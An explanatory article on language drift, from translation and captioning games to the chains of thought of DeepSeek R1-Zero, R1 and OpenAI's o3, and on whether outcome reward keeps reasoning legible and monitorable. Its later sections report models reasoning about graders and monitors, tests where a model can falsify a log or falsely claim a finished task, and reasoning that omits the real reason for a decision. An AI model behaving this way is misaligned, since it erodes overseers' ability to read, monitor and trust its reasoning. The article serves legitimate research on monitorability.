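The negotiation task gave no good way to measure drift, because there was no correct version of a garbled message to compare it with. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) used a translation task that provided one. One network translates a French picture caption into English, and a second translates that English into German without seeing the French. The first network's reward increases with the probability that the second assigns to the correct German. Since the captions also exist in English, the researchers could score the first network's English against them.

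Both networks were first trained on human translations of talks. The scores below are in BLEU, which goes up to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

| Training on the captions | English message | Final German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Second translator only | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both, for the task alone | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both, with image grounding | 14.2 | 26.2 |
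| Both, with a language-model constraint | 23.6 | 27.7 |
| Both, with the constraint and grounding | 24.8 | 28.1 |

Training for the task alone raised the German score by eight points and lowered the English score by almost fifteen. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket, the first translator sent "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" several times. The second translator still produced the German for an older man. One pair of translators used "punk" for "child" in 15 of 35 cases, although nothing in their training data linked the two words.

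The language-model constraint rewards messages to which a separate model of English assigns high probability. It repaired about three quarters of the loss, mostly in grammar and small words. But a message can be probable English and still have the wrong meaning. In Lee and colleagues' example, a message that should convey two elephants and a lion could read "democracy is a political system" and still satisfy the constraint. They therefore added grounding, a reward for messages from which another network could pick out the captioned picture. This brought back more of the content, and they found no swaps like "punk" in the grounded model.

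The constraints that kept the messages close to English also improved the German translations. Lee and colleagues think this is because they limited the messages to a smaller and more stable range, which would make them easier for the second translator to learn.

### Three kinds of drift

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) studies a guessing game in which a speaker sees two cartoon scenes and describes one, and a listener has to pick the one described. The speaker started as a captioning model trained on human captions, and people who read its captions chose correctly 78% of the time on the harder pairs. The speaker was then trained with rewards alongside a listener that was also learning. After this training, that listener chose correctly 82% of the time, but people did so only 62% of the time, where chance is 50%.

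They distinguish three kinds of drift:

- Structural drift affects fluency and grammar. One speaker described a tent scene as "it is camping camping", with many more repetitions.
- Semantic drift changes what words refer to. Another speaker used "tree" for the ground.
- Pragmatic drift changes what a message conveys in context. A speaker wrote "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes, so a person could only guess. The listener chose correctly, perhaps because the two had come to use the sentence for a yellow hat, or for the darker picture.

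Lazaridou and colleagues consider pragmatic drift the most severe kind. To isolate it, they had a speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the target picture. When the reward trained only this choice, people scored 92% and the trained listener 88%. When it also trained how both networks processed the pictures, the listener rose to 96% and people fell to 88%. So text can be true, written entirely by people and easy to follow, yet still give a trained partner information that a human reader doesn't get.

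The speakers that worked best with human listeners left the captioning model unchanged. They drew 20 captions from it and were trained by reward only to choose which one to send. With the better of two versions, people chose correctly 86% of the time. Choosing from 20 samples also limits drift, since no sentence can become more than 20 times as likely as before. But the speaker fails whenever none of the 20 captions is good, which would happen often if the underlying model were worse at the task.

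### Seeded iterated learning

A fixed partner or a frozen captioning model limits drift by limiting what can learn. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, let everything learn but kept returning to imitation. In the French–English–German game, their method goes like this:

1. Train both translators on human translations. These are the first students.
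2. Copy them, and train the copies together on the task for 4,000 steps. The copies are the teachers, and their English starts to drift.
3. Have the first teacher translate French captions into English.
4. Train the first student to imitate those translations, but only for 200 steps.
5. Hold that student fixed, and train the second student for 300 steps to turn its English into German.
6. Discard the teachers and repeat from step 2 with the new students.

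The idea that imitating a drifting teacher can help comes from research on how human languages evolve. In that research, a learner who gets few examples picks up the regular patterns and misses the arbitrary ones, so a short round of imitation should pass on the teacher's consistent improvements and lose many of its oddities. In most rounds, a separate model of English did assign a higher probability to the student's messages than to the teacher's.

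Ordinary task training raised the German score from 15.7 to 27.1 but cut the English score from 29.4 to 14.5. With seeded iterated learning, the German score reached 28.3 and the English score stayed at 29.4. Lu and colleagues also tried mixing human translations into the task training, as Facebook had done. The English score dropped to 19.2 when the human data had little weight and rose to 30.8 when it had a lot, but the German score then reached only 24.6. An intermediate weight gave 29.7 for English and 27.4 for German, so seeded iterated learning had only a small advantage over a well-tuned mixture.

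The researchers directly estimated how each change to the English would affect the German, without using reinforcement learning, and the English still decayed. The cause therefore seems to be the objective rather than one particular algorithm. When they stopped seeded iterated learning partway and continued with ordinary task training, the English score immediately began to fall sharply while the German kept improving. Seeded iterated learning holds back the drift while it runs, but it doesn't remove the incentive to drift.

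Seeded iterated learning also works poorly on rare words. One student model wrote "a man that the datawall of the datad" for a man climbing a rock wall. A follow-up by the same group, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), combined the cycle with human data because mixing in human data alone could collapse late in training, while the cycle alone made models worse at predicting human text.

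This cycle does not seem to depend on translation, so it could also be tried on a chain of thought. Step 4 would be off-policy, but the teacher would recently have been a copy of the student, so its prefixes should be much closer to the student's than a human's would be.

### Why the reward doesn't hold words to their meanings

Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, reduce the problem to a simple game for two players. An instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends the message "push red" or "push blue". An executor reads the message and pushes the red or blue button. Both get a reward if the button is the right one for the picture, whatever the message was. They can earn the full reward by using the words as people do, or by consistently using "red" for blue and "blue" for red.

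Training the executor on human language first doesn't guarantee that the pair will keep the human meanings. Suppose the executor initially follows the ordinary meaning of messages 60% of the time, and a poor instructor sends the correct message only 30% of the time. The pair would succeed 30% of the time if the executor always obeyed and 70% of the time if it always did the opposite, so the reward pushes the executor toward doing the opposite. But because the executor obeys more often than not, the reward pushes the instructor toward the human meanings. Jacob and colleagues prove that the reversed meanings win whenever the two starting probabilities add up to less than 1, as they do here. If the instructor had started at 50%, the same executor would have kept the human meanings.

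To prevent this drift, they train one executor with two instructors whose tasks pair the pictures and buttons in opposite ways. If the executor reversed the words' meanings to suit one instructor's bad habit, it would hurt the other equally. In this small game, the words provably keep their human meanings if the executor starts out better than chance and the instructors start out alike. The same approach reduced drift in a strategy game with real English instructions, though the proof doesn't cover that game.

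Drifted language isn't always a useful code. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained newer language models to play a game in which players discuss which of them is a murderer. When the constraint toward ordinary language was too weak, the models began writing random tokens within a few rounds of training and stopped improving at the game.

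### One model reading its own reasoning

A reasoning model trained by outcome reward resembles these pairs, since it writes a chain of thought and then reads it to produce the answer. The writer and the reader are the same network, so they also change together, which is the arrangement Lewis and colleagues abandoned.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, make the connection explicit. They prove that outcome reward doesn't limit how far a model's text can move from the human distribution, whereas training on a fixed set of examples does limit it. In one of their examples, a small model trained with outcome reward on school arithmetic treats the cost of grooming a dog as the cost of the dog, which looks like semantic drift. They find that drift arises mainly on novel tasks, where the original model lacks the required reasoning. Separate training runs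 from the same starting model also developed different habits of language, as one would expect of private conventions.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. This is less of a problem for readable reasoning than it sounds, because they measure drift by forward KL, which penalizes a model for giving up any human habit, including a mistake. In the hall problem, some people will answer 120 dollars, so a model's measured drift grows without limit as it gets closer to always answering 126, however plain its reasoning. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the change can be entirely in the answers, but they argue that on problems most people get wrong, a model that kept the usual human reasoning and still answered correctly would have to be reading that reasoning in a new way. That's a fair point about hard problems, but their measure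 would also count better reasoning in ordinary English as drift. And in the translation games, constraints on the language raised the task score, because the highest possible reward matters less than the reward that training actually reaches.

The comparison with two agents is also imperfect, because the German translator never saw the French and had only the message to work from, whereas a reasoning model can still see the problem and use the results of its own internal computation when it answers. On an easy problem it may hardly need the text, in which case the reward does little to change the wording or keep it accurate. On a hard problem, the text has to carry intermediate results, so the pressure to turn it into a more efficient code should be stronger.

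The same network also has to process users' text, so if "punk" came to mean "child" in its reasoning, the word would still appear with its ordinary meaning in their questions. This is a bit like sharing an executor between tasks, and it may help keep meanings stable in a model that does many kinds of work. It doesn't guarantee stability, because a network can learn to treat its own text differently from a user's.

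Finally, there's no separate listener to hold fixed. The nearest equivalent would be to give the chain of thought, without its final answer, to a frozen earlier copy of the model, and reward the model being trained only if the copy reaches the right answer. That would discourage a private code, although the model might learn to exploit the copy's weaknesses, as the negotiator did with its imitator. Researchers could also test the same text on people. If the trained model gets much more out of it than they do, the words may have drifted even though every sentence looks normal.

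## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and R1: outcome reward with and without human examples

The dialogue agents of 2017 to 2020 drifted when a reward for success replaced human text as the training signal. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published two reasoning models that let us examine the same change in a modern system. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with an outcome reward and no human examples of reasoning. R1 started from the same imitator, but DeepSeek also gave it readable examples to copy and a reward for keeping to one language. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) quotes a researcher who calls R1 "quite influential".

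### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

Both models began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter network trained to predict the next word in 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. It learned to imitate mostly human writing, though some of the web pages contained answers from OpenAI's models.

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) skipped the usual next step of training a model to copy worked examples, because they worried that copying people would rule out "superior, non-human-like reasoning pathways". In other words, they hoped the reasoning would move away from the human distribution.

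Their method is group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It repeats four steps:

1. Take a question with a checkable answer and have the model write 16 solutions. The instructions ask only that it put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another.
2. Have a program score each solution. A correct answer earns a reward, and so does proper use of the markers.
3. Compute each solution's advantage, A = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation.
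4. Raise the probability of every word in the solutions with a positive advantage, and lower it in those with a negative one.

Suppose the group for the hall problem has only four solutions, all with correct markers, so that we can ignore the format reward:

| Solution | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Plain English throughout, ends in 126 dollars | 1 | +1 |
| Writes 194, reaches 19.75 seats, rechecks partly in Chinese, ends in 126 dollars | 1 | +1 |
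| Rounds 19.75 seats up to 20, ends in 120 dollars | 0 | −1 |
| Rounds 19.75 seats down to 19, ends in 114 dollars | 0 | −1 |

The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so a right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 1. If only one of the four were right, its advantage would be 1.73 and the others would each get −0.58, so rare successes count for more. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

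Every word in a solution gets the same advantage, so training on the partly Chinese solution makes the recheck more likely, but also the slip and the use of Chinese. The slip should still become rarer over many groups because solutions that contain it fail more often, but the reward does not penalize the use of Chinese.

In full, GRPO maximizes the average over the group of

min(ρA, clip(ρ)A) − βK

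Here ρ is the solution's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Clipping ρ to a band around 1 removes the incentive to change the solution's probability much in one update. K estimates the updated model's KL divergence from a reference copy. It equals r − ln r − 1, where r is the reference copy's probability for the solution divided by the updated model's.

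The K term kept R1-Zero only very loosely tied to human text. DeepSeek set β to 0.001, so when a solution has become more probable than in the reference copy, the K term pushes its probability back down at most about a thousandth as strongly as an advantage of 1 pushes it up. DeepSeek also replaced the reference copy with the current model every 400 steps. Training lasted 10,400 steps, so for nearly all of that time the reference copy was a recent version of R1-Zero itself.

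### Better answers, worse prose

Each step used 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million solutions, none of which a person had to read. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking the most common answer from several attempts at each problem raised it to 86.7%. The average human competitor scored 37.8%, according to the supplement to the paper's *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025).

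R1-Zero seems to have learned to check its work as it goes. DeepSeek counted ten words that suggest reflection, such as "mistake", "check" and "wait", and found that they became five to seven times as frequent during training. "Wait" hardly appeared before step 4,000 and surged after step 8,000. But these figures appear to be raw counts, and the solutions also became much longer, so R1-Zero may not have rechecked its work more often per line. The surge in "wait" also came at about the time DeepSeek doubled the maximum solution length to 65,536 tokens, at step 8,200.

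Guo and colleagues report that R1-Zero's reasoning is hard to read and sometimes mixes English and Chinese in one chain of thought. They attribute the mixing to the base model, which was trained mainly on those two languages. They don't measure how hard the text is for people to follow. Mixing languages is a fairly mild form of drift, since bilingual people do it too, and milder than the odd vocabulary of OpenAI's o3. R1-Zero also tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, as mathematicians do.

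### What R1 added

DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages:

1. The base model copied several thousand readable examples.
2. It then trained with GRPO on right answers, with an added reward for staying in one language.
3. DeepSeek used the resulting model to write about 600,000 correct solutions, leaving out those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. A fresh copy of the base model learned from these and from 200,000 samples of other tasks, such as writing and translation.
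4. A last round of reinforcement learning combined right answers and language consistency with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The examples in stage 1 are human mainly in style. According to the *Nature* supplement, R1-Zero wrote the original reasoning, and DeepSeek kept only correct, readable solutions. Annotators rewrote some of these in a natural, conversational voice, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek's motive was mainly commercial, because users like reasoning that sounds like first-person thought. DeepSeek warns that the vivid style mostly reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

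The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, with R1's four stages in order.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1, stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Chinese school mathematics olympiad, 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
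| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |

Guo and colleagues attribute R1's weak start in mathematics to the small number of examples. The final model is better than R1-Zero at programming and about equal on AIME, but 9.3 points worse on the olympiad and 4.3 points worse on the science questions. The table can't show whether making the reasoning readable caused those losses, because the two models also differ in their training data and in how long they trained (about 101,000 GPU hours for R1-Zero and 41,000 for R1).

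### The price of staying in one language

DeepSeek tested the language reward separately. This reward is the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language, and DeepSeek added it to the other rewards.

Suppose 60% of the words in the partly Chinese solution above are English. The four rewards become 2, 1.6, 1 and 1, and the advantages 1.41, 0.47, −0.94 and −0.94. Training still strengthens the mixed solution, but only a third as much as the correct all-English one. If all four solutions had reached the right answer, 126 dollars, the mixed one would have had an advantage of −1.73 and the others 0.58 each. So on easy questions, where every answer is right, the language reward alone determines what the model learns.

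DeepSeek trained a smaller model with and without this reward for about 5,000 steps. The share of words in the target language gradually fell without the reward and held steady with it. The supplement reports comparable accuracy on mathematics and a slight loss on programming with the reward.

This is a rare direct measurement of what humanlike text costs, and the cost looks small. But it covers much less than humanlike reasoning in general:

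- The model was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already copied DeepSeek's cleaned-up reasoning. Even without the reward it seems to have kept most of its words in the target language, since the graph's scale starts at 86%. A much larger model that starts from a bare imitator, as R1-Zero did, might gain more from mixing languages, or less.
- The reward counts words and ignores what they mean, so English words with private meanings would earn full marks. The experiment therefore puts no price on reasoning that is legible, faithful or likely to come from a person.
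- DeepSeek shows one curve for each condition and no estimate of chance variation, so it's hard to tell whether a slight gap is real.
- We don't know why programming suffered. Mixed languages may really help a model reason about code. Or the extra reward may just have diluted the signal about right answers, as it did when the advantage of the mixed solution fell from 1 to 0.47. Rewarding some irrelevant feature of the text in a third run would have helped to tell these apart.

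### R1's reasoning beside a person's

Text in one language can still be unlike what a person would write. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) compares R1's chains of thought with psychological findings on human problem solving. R1 restates the problem, reaches a provisional answer, then reconsiders it, often many times. People more often start with a quick guess or a plan and keep track of how sure they are. R1 rarely guesses first, plans as it goes, and repeatedly reopens points it has just confirmed.

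In one of their problems, a robe takes two bolts of blue fiber and half that much white. R1 correctly got three bolts, then kept returning to what "half that much" might refer to. Another problem is to count the ways eight people can sit around a table if three of them want to sit together. R1 found the right answer, 720, in its first pass, but by its twentieth round of reconsideration it had also arrived at 240 and 480. Rechecking can fix a mistake, but evidently it can also lead R1 to doubt a correct result. A person might have written almost any one of these lines, but probably wouldn't have written the whole sequence.

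Marjanović and colleagues also tested R1 on sentences that people find hard. "While the secretary typed the memo neared completion" leads many readers to think at first that the secretary typed the memo. Across 114 such sentences, R1 usually wrote 200 to 300 tokens more than for the same content in a clearer order. It also wrote more about the sentences that people misunderstood more often, with a rank correlation of −0.54 between the number of tokens it wrote and human accuracy. R1 wrote over 1,000 extra tokens for sentences like "More girls graduated from high school last year than John did", which sounds fine but makes an impossible comparison.

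So R1's effort rises roughly where human effort does. But it often used around 1,000 tokens, and sometimes 3,000, on control sentences that English speakers understand at once, such as one comparing girls with boys. Marjanović and colleagues add that some of the resemblance to people may come from DeepSeek's selection and rewriting of the training text, so the resemblance isn't good evidence that outcome reward by itself produces human ways of thinking.

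In another test, they asked R1 to draw pictures with keyboard characters. The picture in its answer often differed from the last draft in its reasoning, even when R1 had labeled that draft as final.

### Does outcome reward tie the reasoning to the answer?

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about this. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small reasoning models with GRPO for 800 steps on mathematics, programming, science, instruction following or mixtures of these. To measure monitorability, they added misleading hints to test questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favors answer B. A second model then used the chain of thought to classify whether the hint had influenced the answer. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the second model correctly identifies both the answers that were influenced and those that were not.

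Within the first 300 steps, the best score exceeded the starting score by an average of 0.06 with science training and 0.17 with instruction-following training. Later steps added at most 0.09, and with mathematics training the score fell by 0.04. The early figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to exceed the starting score even if nothing has changed. The improvement also depended on the data, and science training made one model considerably less monitorable on programming questions.

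Xiong and colleagues link the gains to sharper output distributions. As training proceeds, the model concentrates its probability on fewer continuations, making its reasoning more uniform and perhaps easier to monitor. For one model, monitorability on medical questions had a correlation of about −0.82 with entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability. In the more monitorable versions, attention (the mechanism by which a network draws on earlier text) from the answer to the question was higher, but attention from the answer to the reasoning was usually lower. They warn that this could give a false sense of security, since the reasoning might mention the hint without causing the answer.

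The gains were smaller when the researchers allowed longer solutions or used harder problems. One model trained on mathematics had an average score of 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens and 0.29 with 8,192. Training on hard problems gave 0.21, compared with 0.39 for easy ones. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 13 times as many steps and with far longer solutions, so R1-Zero may not have made the same gains.

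Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, began with a 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to follow instructions but had no reinforcement learning for reasoning. They trained it separately on 40 tasks, many of them puzzles, and used two measures:

- Causal importance shows how much the answer depends on the reasoning. The researchers cut the chain of thought off after each token, make the model answer at once, and compare the probability of its eventual answer with the probability after the full chain. If the cuts make no difference, the score is 0.
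- Sufficiency shows whether the reasoning points to an answer by itself. The researchers delete any statement of the answer and ask another model to work it out from the chain of thought, once with the question and once without. The chain passes if both attempts give the same answer.

Outcome reward lowered causal importance on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. The two measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On one task, transforming a grid of numbers, the reasoning shrank to a vague plan that left out the intermediate grids. On tasks where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well, so the reasoning had probably contributed little.

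Both studies can be right, partly because they measure different properties. Suppose a model has settled on answer B before it starts writing, and always mentions the professor who favors B. It would do well on the hint test, because the monitor can see what influenced it, but would score close to 0 for causal importance.

Yu and colleagues have direct evidence that the starting point also matters. For eight tasks with scores near zero, they had the model copy some explanations by o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, before reward training. The scores below are approximate readings at the end of the reward training.

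| Explanations copied first | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Both scores kept rising during reward training if the model had first copied explanations, and fell if it had not. Final accuracy was about 30% with no explanations and between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. The models of Xiong and colleagues had all copied long chains of thought before their reward training, so they resemble the lower rows. Outcome reward seems to strengthen reasoning that already helps with the answer, and to let reasoning decay when the model can answer without it. Yu and colleagues also prevented the decay without using examples, by adding either score to the reward, and accuracy stayed about the same.

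This suggests that R1's readable examples may have improved more than its style, by giving the outcome reward some useful reasoning to build on from the start. But R1-Zero probably didn't need that help on competition mathematics, where few problems can be answered immediately. Its accuracy on AIME rose by 62 points, and in the much smaller model, gains of that size went with reasoning that was both used and sufficient. R1-Zero's chains of thought may therefore have affected its answers even where people found them hard to read.

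## OpenAI's o3 and the dispute over whether drift is the default

R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese, but each word kept its usual meaning. The chains of thought of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025, are stranger. Much of the text is ordinary English, though clipped, but words such as "overshadow", "illusions", "vantage", "marinade" and "disclaim" repeatedly appear where they make no obvious sense, sometimes several in a row, as in "disclaim disclaim illusions".

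Researchers disagree about whether the drift in o3's reasoning is the default result of outcome reward or an accident of OpenAI's training. If outcome reward makes words lose their usual meanings unless something prevents it, anyone who uses it to correct an imitator's errors also needs a way to keep those meanings stable. If o3 was an accident, a developer who starts from a model with clear reasoning may be able to keep it clear with little extra effort.

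### How common the odd words are

Bronson Schoen and colleagues counted such words in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception. They compared o3's reasoning with web text from 2017. The most striking figure, which participants in the later dispute cite from the paper's charts, is that o3 used "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often as it appeared on the web. A ratio that high is possible only for a word that people seldom use. If "overshadow" were one in every three million words on the web, for example, it would have been as many as one in every 50 words of o3's reasoning.

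o3 also used the odd words more often when answering graduate-level science questions than when researchers tested it for scheming, so the words aren't specific to writing about misconduct. 1a3orn, a pseudonymous writer who doubts that drift is the default, had assumed that the published examples were about the oddest one in a thousand, but withdrew that claim when another participant pointed to the counts.

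### Words that changed meaning during training

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied a stage of o3's training, before any safety training, in which OpenAI used reinforcement learning only to make the model more capable. They compared saved versions of the model on five tests, in which it could, for example, falsify a log or claim to have finished an impossible programming task.

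As training went on, the model reasoned more and more about how somebody might score or monitor it, even when the scenario didn't mention this. Schoen and Nitishinskaya call this metagaming. The model often used unexpected words for it, such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". These words were rare early in training. Later they became more common and more often referred to something outside the scenario, such as whoever was grading the model. The researchers had to read a lot of text by hand to find these words, which don't stand out the way "disclaim" does.

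Something similar may have happened to the name "Redwood". The evaluator METR had noticed that GPT-5 sometimes correctly inferred that it was being tested, but attributed the test to the wrong organization, such as Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that this may not be a mistake, because "Redwood" seems to stand for almost anything connected with AI safety or testing. In their five tests, "Redwood" appeared more often than "OpenAI", at up to 0.35 uses per 1,000 tokens.

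This looks like the semantic drift of the earlier dialogue agents, one of which wrote "tree" for the ground. It's milder, since a reader can guess how "scoreboard" came to mean a grader. The timing rules out safety training as the cause of the growth in metagaming. Longer reasoning doesn't explain it either, because metagaming became more common in the log test while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

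The evidence is limited because Schoen and Nitishinskaya had no comparison run that differed only in the reward. A model that thinks more about graders also needs more words for them, so the counts may have changed partly because the model was thinking about different things. But that wouldn't explain why it wrote "aggregator" instead of "grader".

### Schoen's case for drift by default

In long online exchanges in 2026, Schoen argued that outcome reward will shift the meanings of words enough to make the reasoning harder for people to monitor, unless developers do something specific to prevent it. Schoen doesn't claim that models invent a new language, that drift is impossible to fix, or that long strings of junk words are normal. Schoen compares the drift to the private shorthand people develop in their phone notes, which eventually nobody else can read. Human languages also drift apart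 when their speakers live apart.

Schoen's best evidence is the changes in o3 before safety training. Schoen also cites R1-Zero, which had little constraint on its language and whose reasoning DeepSeek found hard to read, and a paper from Meta in which reinforcement learning strengthened gibberish.

Other participants pointed to OpenAI's later models. The excerpts METR published from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max resemble o3's reasoning and contain some of the same odd words. Apollo Research found that 0.55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% of GPT-5's. The foreign words often made sense in context.

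One objection is that many other models reason in clear English. Schoen answers that their developers may have trained the reasoning to be clear, as Anthropic did with some Claude models. If so, those models don't show what happens without that training.

### The case that o3 is an outlier

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist has read reasoning from many model families, including Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi, and found none as strange as o3's. Some of these models are more capable than o3, and some probably had more reinforcement learning. Even R1-Zero's reasoning seemed much easier to read than o3's to nostalgebraist, though its developers used a simple recipe and cared little about legibility. If o3's style were the default, some other company should have ended up with it by accident.

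nostalgebraist doesn't conclude that clear English is the default instead. The claim is that the pressure to get right answers doesn't yet determine the style of the reasoning, so it can go various ways depending on the starting model and the details of training.

1a3orn puts more weight on midtraining, a stage between ordinary next-word training and reinforcement learning in which developers train a model on selected material, often including an earlier model's reasoning. A model can pick up an earlier model's style this way. 1a3orn suspects that OpenAI trained its GPT-5 models partly on o3's reasoning. If so, their odd words aren't evidence for drift beyond what o3 already provides.

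1a3orn also examined DeepSeek V3.2, which seemed to be starting a language of its own while working out the order of several events named after animals. As its reasoning went on, it dropped verbs and spaces, shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and occasionally switched to Chinese. These changes looked like an efficient new code because DeepSeek had penalized long reasoning in training.

But the abbreviations didn't save tokens. "Dog" is one token, while "Dg" is two. One passage took 92 tokens in the model's shorthand and 89 with the words written out. One Chinese phrase contained a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one (both are pronounced *dào*). People who type Chinese by sound on an English keyboard easily make this mistake, but a model doesn't type. 1a3orn concludes that the model was imitating the hurried notes of human problem solvers.

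This is good evidence against an efficient new code, and it also illustrates that untidy text can be quite probable under the human distribution. It's weaker evidence against Schoen, who doesn't predict an efficient code. DeepSeek also rewarded V3.2 for staying in one language, so we can't tell from this model what happens to the language of reasoning without such a constraint.

### Replies on both sides

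Schoen has since been surprised to learn that the long repetitions in the released o3 seem to come mostly from its later safety training, in which OpenAI used supervised training directly on the chain of thought. This partly supports the critics. Without the repetitions the text looks much less broken, but the meanings of words have still shifted, so Schoen thinks the critics are wrong to keep treating the repetitions as the main issue.

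The published excerpts from before safety training mostly fit this account. They contain no long strings of junk, but one already has "(makes illusions)" in the middle of a sentence about reward, and another has an out-of-place "vantage". So safety training probably amplified a habit the model already had.

nostalgebraist replies that the earlier text is still harder to read than any other company's. The discovery also weakens the argument about hidden countermeasures. Here is a known case of direct training on the chain of thought, and it made the text worse. Why assume that such training explains the clear text of other models? Schoen answers that this lumps together different kinds of training. Copying reasoning about safety rules needn't have the same effect as a reward for sounding helpful and harmless.

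They also disagree about whether the odd text helps the model reason. nostalgebraist points to an o3 transcript in which the model wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times before it broke out of the loop, which would be a very inefficient way to compute anything. Models also seem confused by the odd words when a user's message contains them. Schoen agrees that the loops are useless, but not that the rest of the odd text is. Schoen also objects that a model may process a word in its own reasoning differently from the same word in a message. This objection seems right, and it makes the question hard to settle by asking a model what the odd words in its reasoning meant.

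The most promising evidence from outside OpenAI was a paper by a researcher known as Jozdien, which scored several models' reasoning for illegibility. R1-Zero scored 4.59, R1 scored 4.30 and Qwen's QwQ scored 3.78, where a higher score means less legible text. Schoen took this to show that the problem extends beyond OpenAI. nostalgebraist repeated the R1 experiment using a different company's servers and got much clearer text and much higher accuracy, so some of the original garbling may have come from the way the first company ran the model. Jozdien had already replied to an earlier objection of this kind, to Schoen's satisfaction. Even if the scores are right, they pose a problem for Schoen's argument, because R1-Zero and R1 scored so similarly that DeepSeek's countermeasures would have achieved very little.

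nostalgebraist's most general complaint is that Schoen's view rules nothing out. If a model's reasoning is illegible, that counts in favor of default drift. If it's legible, the developers must have used a countermeasure, or might have. Schoen had cited R1's reasoning as illegible, and then, when nostalgebraist called it legible, pointed out that DeepSeek had taken steps to make it so. Schoen's answer was that these are claims about two models. R1-Zero shows the problem, and R1 shows what is left of it after treatment.

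That answers the point about R1, but not the general complaint. Companies seldom disclose what they did to the reasoning text, so finished models can hardly count as evidence against Schoen's view. The view does predict that words will shift in any long enough run that uses only outcome reward. The rival view, that it depends on the details, has a similar weakness because it is compatible with any mixture of clear and unclear models.

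### Vestigial reasoning

Vestigial reasoning is one proposed explanation for how reward could strengthen words that do nothing. It is named after organs that an animal has inherited but no longer uses. On this account, reward reinforces whatever accompanied success, and nothing later removes it.

Suppose a model is learning the hall problem with a method like DeepSeek's GRPO, which gives every word in a solution the same advantage. At first the model often gets 12 × 17 wrong, but it tends to redo the multiplication after writing "let me double-check". Solutions with this phrase are correct more often, so the phrase becomes more common. Later the model learns to get 204 right at once. The phrase no longer affects the answer, but solutions with it get the same reward as those without it, so the reward doesn't train the model to stop writing it.

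A word that never helped can spread only by luck. Suppose half the solutions in each group are right, and one solution in each group contains a stray "marinade". The word gets an advantage of +1 if that solution is right and −1 if it is wrong. If the word makes no difference, these are equally likely, and the average push is zero. But the pushes rarely cancel exactly, and after 100 such groups they typically leave a net push of about 10 in one direction or the other. Without a penalty on length or a constraint toward ordinary language, nothing counteracts this drift. Because the drift is random, separate training runs should pick up different junk words.

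The clearest example comes from an experiment by Andy Arditi and colleagues. They trained a model to approve or refuse loan applications, rewarding it according to a hidden rule, such as approving Canadians. When they then prevented the model from writing any reasoning, its answers mostly stayed the same and its accuracy fell only slightly. By then the network could apply the rule without the reasoning, even though the reasoning looked useful.

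Reward can also remove the true reason for a decision from the model's written reasoning. Another hidden rule required the model to approve only applicants with negative net income. A model that starts reasoning about income will probably favor applicants who have some, which is wrong under this rule. Reward therefore likely strengthens reasoning about something else, while the network learns the real rule without writing it down.

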